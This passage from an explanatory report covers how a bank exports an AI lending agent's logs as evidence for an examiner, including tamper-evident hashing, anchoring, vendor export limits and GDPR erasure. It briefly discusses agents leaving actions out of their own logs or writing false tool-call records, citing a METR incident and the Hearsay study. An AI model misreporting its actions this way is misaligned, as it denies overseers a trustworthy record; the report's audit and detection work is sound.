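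Older rules such as PCI DSS and Rule 17a-4 include tamper protection, but these provisions were written for payment systems and brokerage records. Whether they extend to AI agents would have to be shown separately. Mondaq's *Recordkeeping In The Blockchain Era* describes an SEC proposal from September 2026 for transfer agents, which are firms that keep lists of shareholders and are unrelated to AI agents. The proposal would require them to have controls against unauthorised changes and an audit trail for each user.

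Other changes favour keeping less data. The SEC no longer requires WORM storage. Corso (2026) reported in *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* on 30 November that the agency is preparing to reduce the "compliance burdens" of investment advisers' records. In Europe, data protection law limits how much of a prompt a company may keep.

Completeness is the weakest part of the claim. Bengio and colleagues recommend logging an agent's goals, the plans it rejected and the way retrieved information influenced its decisions. No regime in the table requires all of that. Regulation B comes closest to requiring an explanation, but the bank can comply with a score, a list of factors and an accurate letter. Making a log tamper-evident doesn't show that it is complete either, a point Kainan and Hershman make about signatures.

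The claim is more convincing as a summary of recommended practice than of regulatory requirements. Evidence of convergence is stronger for agent identity. Besides Singapore's recommendation, the companion report cites a US cybersecurity centre that considers identification and authorisation essential to the wider use of agents, a Chinese plan for a central register of agents, and Chinese standards in preparation for agent identity codes. Much of this is also guidance or unfinished work, but the texts at least address the same problem.

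If a vendor tells the bank that "regulators require tamper-evident agent logs", the bank should ask for the exact provision. PCI DSS does have such a requirement, but it doesn't apply to an agent that never handles card data. The bank may still want tamper-evident logs for its lending decisions in case an applicant sues.

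## How logs are exported as evidence

The lending agent refused application A-20417 on 5 October 2026. On 12 January 2027, 99 days later, a bank examiner asks why. The bank has to send records that the examiner can read and check without access to the bank's monitoring tool.

### From the question to a set of records

A compliance officer first suspends deletion of anything connected with the application, then writes down the scope of the request. The session that ended with the refusal isn't enough to explain it, so she also includes the credit policy in force that day, the score, any alert about the session and any earlier session on the same application. She leaves out other applicants' records.

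She has to search the trace store twice. A search for A-20417 finds only the spans that contain that number, and the model calls may not contain it. She then searches for the trace identifier from those results, which returns all 18 spans. She saves both searches, the time she ran them and the number of results, so that someone can later tell whether the export is missing a page of results.

The other facts are in other systems, and each needs a field that links it to the trace.

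| System | Linking field | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Document store | Reference on the span | Credit report and bank statements |
| Scoring model | Application number | 125 points against a pass mark of 168 |
| Approval system | Application number | Whether a manager had to confirm the refusal |
| Mail server | Message identifier | The letter and the time it left |
| Staff directory | User identifier | The loan officer who opened the case |

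Linking records by time alone is risky because systems may use different time zones. The trace has the refusal at 10:42 UTC, while the mail server has the letter at 12:42 local summer time. Email addresses are also unreliable because people change them. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, a guide to the company's export interface, recommends linking records by a user identifier that stays the same when a name or email address changes.

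The officer then maps the records to common field names, since one system may use `application_id` and another `case_ref` for the same number. She also keeps the originals so the examiner can check the mapping for mistakes.

The officer then redacts the bank statements, because they show payments to the applicant's relatives and her doctor and the refusal didn't depend on them. Redaction is harder if the log is tamper-evident. Such logs use digests, or hashes, which are short values computed from the data. Changing one character changes the digest, so redacting a record makes it look forged.

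The bank can avoid this by computing a separate digest for each sensitive field and basing the record's hash on those digests instead of the text. The examiner then receives either the field or its digest, and the record's hash matches either way. Each digest should include a random value, called a salt. Without it, anyone could recover a withheld birth date by hashing all 36,500 or so dates in a century and looking for a match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent logs, encrypts the contents of every event and lets the operator disclose events one at a time.

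### The record and its manifest

Here is a shortened version of the decision record:

```json
{
  "sequence": 34811,
  "time": "2026-10-05T10:42:07.310Z",
  "application_id": "A-20417",
  "trace_id": "9f3c1a7be2d04865b1c7a90e4d5f2836",
  "agent": "lending-agent 3.2",
  "user_id": "officer-0312",
  "decision": "refuse",
  "amount_eur": 12000,
  "score": 125,
  "pass_mark": 168,
  "main_reasons": ["past payments", "debt compared with income"],
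  "policy": "credit-policy 2026-09-01",
  "approval": "not required",
  "credit_report": {
    "reference": "CR-88213",
    "birth_date": "withheld, sha256:5d0e..."
  }
}
```

The manifest lists the contents of the package and how the bank obtained them:

```json
{
  "request": "Examiner's letter of 12 January 2027",
  "scope": "Application A-20417, all sessions",
  "queries": [
    {"system": "trace store", "filter": "trace_id = 9f3c...",
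     "run_at": "2027-01-13T09:20:00Z", "results": 18}
  ],
  "files": [
    {"name": "decision.json", "records": 1, "sha256": "c41f..."},
    {"name": "trace.json", "records": 18, "sha256": "07ab..."},
    {"name": "inclusion-proof.json", "hashes": 17, "sha256": "93d2..."}
  ],
  "withheld": ["bank statements", "birth date on credit report"],
  "known_gaps": ["No operating-system log for this date"],
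  "log_root": {"date": "2026-10-05", "entries": 80000, "root": "e27b..."}
}
```

Anthropic recommends similar details for chain of custody, namely the source of the records, the query, the time of the export and a digest of each record. Listing the withheld items and known gaps tells the examiner what else to ask for and protects the bank from an accusation that it passed off a partial answer as a full one.

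The officer signs the manifest and uploads the package to the examiner's portal. The examiner should get the bank's public key by another route, because someone able to replace the package could replace a key sent with it. The examiner then checks the package:

1. Use the key to verify the signature on the manifest.
2. Compute the digest of each file and compare it with the manifest.
3. Use the inclusion proof to check that the decision record was in the log for 5 October.
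4. Compare the records with something the bank didn't write, such as the credit bureau's own log.

### What each format loses

The record above uses the bank's own fields. Standard formats are easier for other programs to read, but each leaves something out.

| Format | What it keeps | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry data | The tree of steps, with times, tools and models | Approvals, policy versions and reasons, unless the bank added them |
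| Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) | The user, operation and outcome, in a form shared by many security tools | The meaning of lending fields |
| CSV | One row per event, readable in any spreadsheet | Nested data and some number formats |
| PDF | A layout suited to a human reader | The original data needed to search or verify records |

OCSF is a common vocabulary for security events. It can represent `send_decision` as a call to a program, with the status "Success" because the call worked. An examiner who counted statuses would miss that the applicant didn't get the loan. The score and the reasons have no obvious place in an OCSF event, so they would probably go into a catch-all field that each company fills in differently.

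When someone opens a CSV file in a spreadsheet, the program may change values, such as turning account number 004512 into 4512. Saving the file then changes its digest.

The bank should send the original records in JSON, with a short PDF that explains the decision and cites the records by number. In measurements by He and Yu, OpenTelemetry records averaged 512 bytes in JSON and 149 in binary form, a difference that matters for an archive but not for 18 spans.

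### What current products export

Microsoft Purview, a compliance suite, creates an audit record when someone uses Microsoft's Copilot assistants or some other AI applications. According to Microsoft, the record contains the user, the time and place, and references to the files the application opened. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026) points out that the record doesn't include the text of the conversation. Microsoft retains prompts and responses under separate policies, and for some AI applications only if the customer has turned on content capture.

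Purview's CSV export is limited to 50,000 records per search, or 100,000 with the premium version. Microsoft warns that the file is incomplete if a search finds more. If Purview created one record for each lending session, five days of sessions would reach the standard limit. The export also puts most of each record's details into a single column as JSON.

Microsoft keeps audit records for AI applications from other companies for 180 days, and only for customers who turn on pay-as-you-go billing. According to *Control 3.1*, a third-party guide, the premium version keeps records from services such as email and file storage for one year by default, but keeps Copilot records for 180 days unless the customer sets a longer period. 180 days is a few days short of the AI Act's six months.

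OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), updated in December 2025, describes exporting logs from a company's ChatGPT workspace as unchangeable files that each cover a set period. OpenAI keeps these files for 30 days and tells customers who need them longer to download them continuously. If the lending agent had run in such a workspace, its log for 5 October would have expired in early November, more than two months before the examiner's question. An export program also needs maintenance, since OpenAI replaced its system for conversation logs in March 2026 and scheduled the old one for removal in June.

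Anthropic's Compliance API keeps a record of activities, such as the creation of a chat, for six years. Recording starts when the customer first enables the API and, with a small exception, doesn't include earlier activity. According to Anthropic, a simpler CSV download covers the past 180 days and leaves out chat titles and contents. Anthropic recommends the API for regular use.

Anthropic's API omits much of the record for companies that build their own agents. If the lending agent called Claude with an ordinary API key, this API would return neither the prompts nor the model's responses, so the bank would have to answer the examiner from its own traces. When this API does return session transcripts, they omit the model's thinking and tool definitions.

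The API also returns no total count or checksum, so a customer has to record each export's start point, end point and number of records. Some activities enter the index late, so Anthropic suggests querying older periods again or overlapping the time windows, then removing duplicates.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash chain makes each record's hash depend on the one before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls, uses a chain of this form:

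$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, r_i),$$

where $H$ is the hash function SHA-256, $i$ is the sequence number, $r_i$ is the record in a standard encoding and $\|$ means joining the pieces end to end. If someone changes the score in record 34,811, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. A program that recomputes the chain from the start can report the first place where it breaks.

The chain is inconvenient for a request about one application. To connect record 34,811 to the last hash of the day, the examiner would need the 45,189 records after it, or at least their digests.

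A Merkle tree solves this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains, the root. With four records, the tree looks like this:

$$\text{root} = H\bigl(H(a \,\|\, b) \,\|\, H(c \,\|\, d)\bigr),$$

where $a$ to $d$ are the hashes of the records. (Real systems add a marker to distinguish a record's hash from a combined one.) To prove that the third record is in the tree, the bank supplies $d$ and $H(a \| b)$. The examiner computes $c$ from the record, combines it with $d$, combines the result with $H(a \| b)$ and compares the answer with the root.

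Each additional hash doubles the number of records the proof can cover. Sixteen hashes cover 65,536 records and 17 cover 131,072, so a proof for one of the bank's 80,000 daily tool calls needs at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports 448-byte proofs, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 agent actions. The examiner learns nothing about other applicants except a few hashes.

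A similar proof can show that an earlier version of the log is the unchanged beginning of a later one. The computing overhead is low. Zhang's system records about 400 actions a second, while the lending agent makes about two tool calls a second in its busy morning hour.

He and Yu combine both structures, with a tree inside each batch of records and a chain linking the batches. With 256 records per batch, the protection adds 0.67 bytes per record, or about 54 kilobytes a day for the bank's tool calls. Their verifier detected all 500 changes they made to stored data.

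### Signatures, time stamps and the missing end of a log

Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute all its hashes. A digital signature makes such a rewrite harder to hide. The bank signs the root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. One signature covers all 80,000 records. But an administrator who has both the log and the private key can still produce a new version that passes every check.

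Removing the newest records is even easier. If someone deletes the last 200 of the day's 80,000 records, the remaining 79,800 still form a valid chain, because none of their hashes depend on the deleted records. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, notes that a shortened log looks the same as one that was always shorter. Its verifier can detect the deletion only if it gets the latest hash and the entry count from an independent source.

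The bank therefore needs an anchor, a copy of the latest hash and count that its own administrators can't change. One option is to use a time-stamping authority that follows the internet standard RFC 3161. The bank sends the authority a digest rather than the records, and the authority returns a signed statement that the digest existed at a certain time. In the EU, a "qualified" electronic time stamp carries a legal presumption that its date and time are accurate.

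*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain as the anchor, but says that time-stamping services and public logs may offer similar protection under different trust assumptions. Whoever runs the agent must not control the anchor. For the bank, a time-stamping authority would be simpler, and the examiner may already trust one.

Records are exposed to tampering until the next anchor. If the log is anchored only at midnight, someone could alter the 10:42 refusal at any time before then. He and Yu work out the cost of anchoring after every 1,024 records. At the bank's average rate, those anchors would be about 18 minutes apart.

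Write-once (WORM) storage prevents changes instead of revealing them. The bank can lock each day's log until a set date, but some products let certain administrators lift the lock early, so the examiner should ask which setting the bank used. Write-once storage also preserves any record that someone falsified before it arrived.

### Agentic Process Evidence

The tools above protect a log but don't connect it to an outcome. Kainan and Hershman proposed Agentic Process Evidence in October 2026 to let someone start from an outcome and find every session that contributed to it. The proposal has two parts.

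A session log must contain a session identifier, the name and version of the software that ran the agent, and at least one event with a time. A separate signed statement about the whole process contains the outcome with its digest, the kind of process, the result, the accountable owner, and the start and end times. It can also list each session log with its address and digest. The statement uses in-toto, an existing format for signed claims about how software was built.

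A program outside the agent then checks the statement before the outcome takes effect. It verifies the signature, confirms that the statement is about the right outcome, fetches the logs and compares their digests. If anything is missing, the program blocks the process. For lending, the bank would have to treat the drafted decision as the outcome and send the letter only after the check. A second signed statement can record whether the session followed written policies, as judged by a language model or a similar program.

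Some of the design's flexibility would weaken the exported records as evidence. In customer support cases, a company may leave out the session log if it contains another company's secrets, so an examiner could receive a signed summary without the steps behind it. The software that signs the statement also supplies the names of the human reviewers, who do not sign anything.

The paper describes the components but "does not report them in operation". Its sample records are illustrations, so it is unknown how often a real deployment would lose a session or block a valid result.

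### Which claims the records can support

The examiner may follow up with a broader question. Suppose the bank states that "a manager approves every large refusal". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that such a sentence can't be checked until it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period covered;
- the records needed, who writes each one, and that an auditor can obtain them;
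- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The bank could rewrite its claim to cover every refusal above 20,000 euros that the agent sent in October 2026 under the credit policy of 1 September. The evidence would be the agent's trace, the approval system's log and the mail server's log. The claim could then receive one of three verdicts.

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The mail log is complete, and every large refusal in it has an earlier approval | Supported |
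| One refusal of 35,000 euros has no approval, and the approval log is complete | Contradicted |
| One refusal has no approval, but the approval log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |

One exception is enough to contradict the claim, but supporting it requires evidence about every refusal. Zhao derives three conditions for support. First, something other than the agent's own log must show that no action is missing. Second, the approval must cover the specific action, and an independent system must have recorded it. A manager's click on "confirm" in the agent's chat window isn't enough if only the agent's software records it. Third, the auditor must test for completeness and tampering separately.

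The proofs compare two possible histories. In one, the agent sent only approved refusals. In the other, it also sent an unapproved refusal and left it out of its log. An auditor who has only the agent's log sees the same evidence in both cases, so no reliable rule can return "supported".

Zhao's model assumes that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them. METR found false tool-call records in the Hugging Face incident, which casts doubt on that assumption. The conditions for support still hold without it, because an agent that can also invent records gives the auditor even less to rely on. But an invented refusal could wrongly contradict the claim, so the bank should count a refusal only if the mail server also recorded the letter. The paper's example is constructed, and Zhao hasn't tested how well auditors can apply the method.

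### Deleting personal data from a hash chain

The applicant may later ask the bank to erase her data. Deleting her records would break the chain, but the bank can plan for this when it creates the log:

1. Encrypt each applicant's details with a separate key.
2. Compute the record's hash from the decision and a salted digest of the details.
3. To erase the details, destroy the key and every copy of it, along with the salt.
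4. Add a new record that the erasure took place.

The chain still verifies because the hashed data hasn't changed. *aiAuthZ* uses a version of this method that clears the encrypted details from old rows, keeps the rows and records the redaction in the chain. Destroying the key matters most for backups and write-once storage, where the bank can't clear the encrypted text.

A joint application needs more care. If a couple's details share one key, erasing one person's data also erases the other's.

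It is less certain that this counts as erasure in law. The GDPR doesn't define the term or mention destroying keys. A regulator might object that the encrypted text still exists and that someone could have copied the key or might one day break the encryption. The remaining row, which contains an application number, a time and a refusal, may also be personal data, because the bank may be able to link the number to a person through another system. The claim in *aiAuthZ* that erasure and an unbroken audit history can coexist is technically sound, but it doesn't settle these legal questions.

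Destroying the key also does not affect the readable copy the examiner received. The GDPR generally requires the bank to tell recipients about an erasure, so the bank needs a list of everyone who received an export.

### What a valid export does not prove

Even if the package for A-20417 passes every check, the log could still be incomplete, and *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Hearsay* (2026) tests a remedy in which a separate process keeps a second log of everything the agent's software sends to the model and receives from it. One check looks for events missing from the agent's own record, and another for events that appear only there. Zhao reports that the second log exposed all 28 omissions and fabrications the researchers planted, while a hash chain over the agent's own record exposed none.

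But the comparison has to be automatic. *Hearsay* reports that people or programs that examined the second log alongside the agent's record answered questions no better than with the record alone. Most of what they cited from the second log was the agent's own words, which may be false even when the log reproduces them exactly.

The records may also be authentic but wrong. If the credit report belongs to someone else with the same name, every hash will still match. Comparing birth dates would reveal the mistake, but the bank withheld the one on the credit report. The examiner can ask for that date and its salt, then use the digest to check whether the bank has supplied the original value.

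A valid package also does not establish that the refusal was lawful. It can show that the agent applied the policy of 1 September, but that policy might be discriminatory. Kainan and Hershman state that using their format does not certify compliance. To find out whether the agent treats similar applicants alike, the examiner would need the outcomes of thousands of applications, so the compliance officer would have to start again with a new scope.
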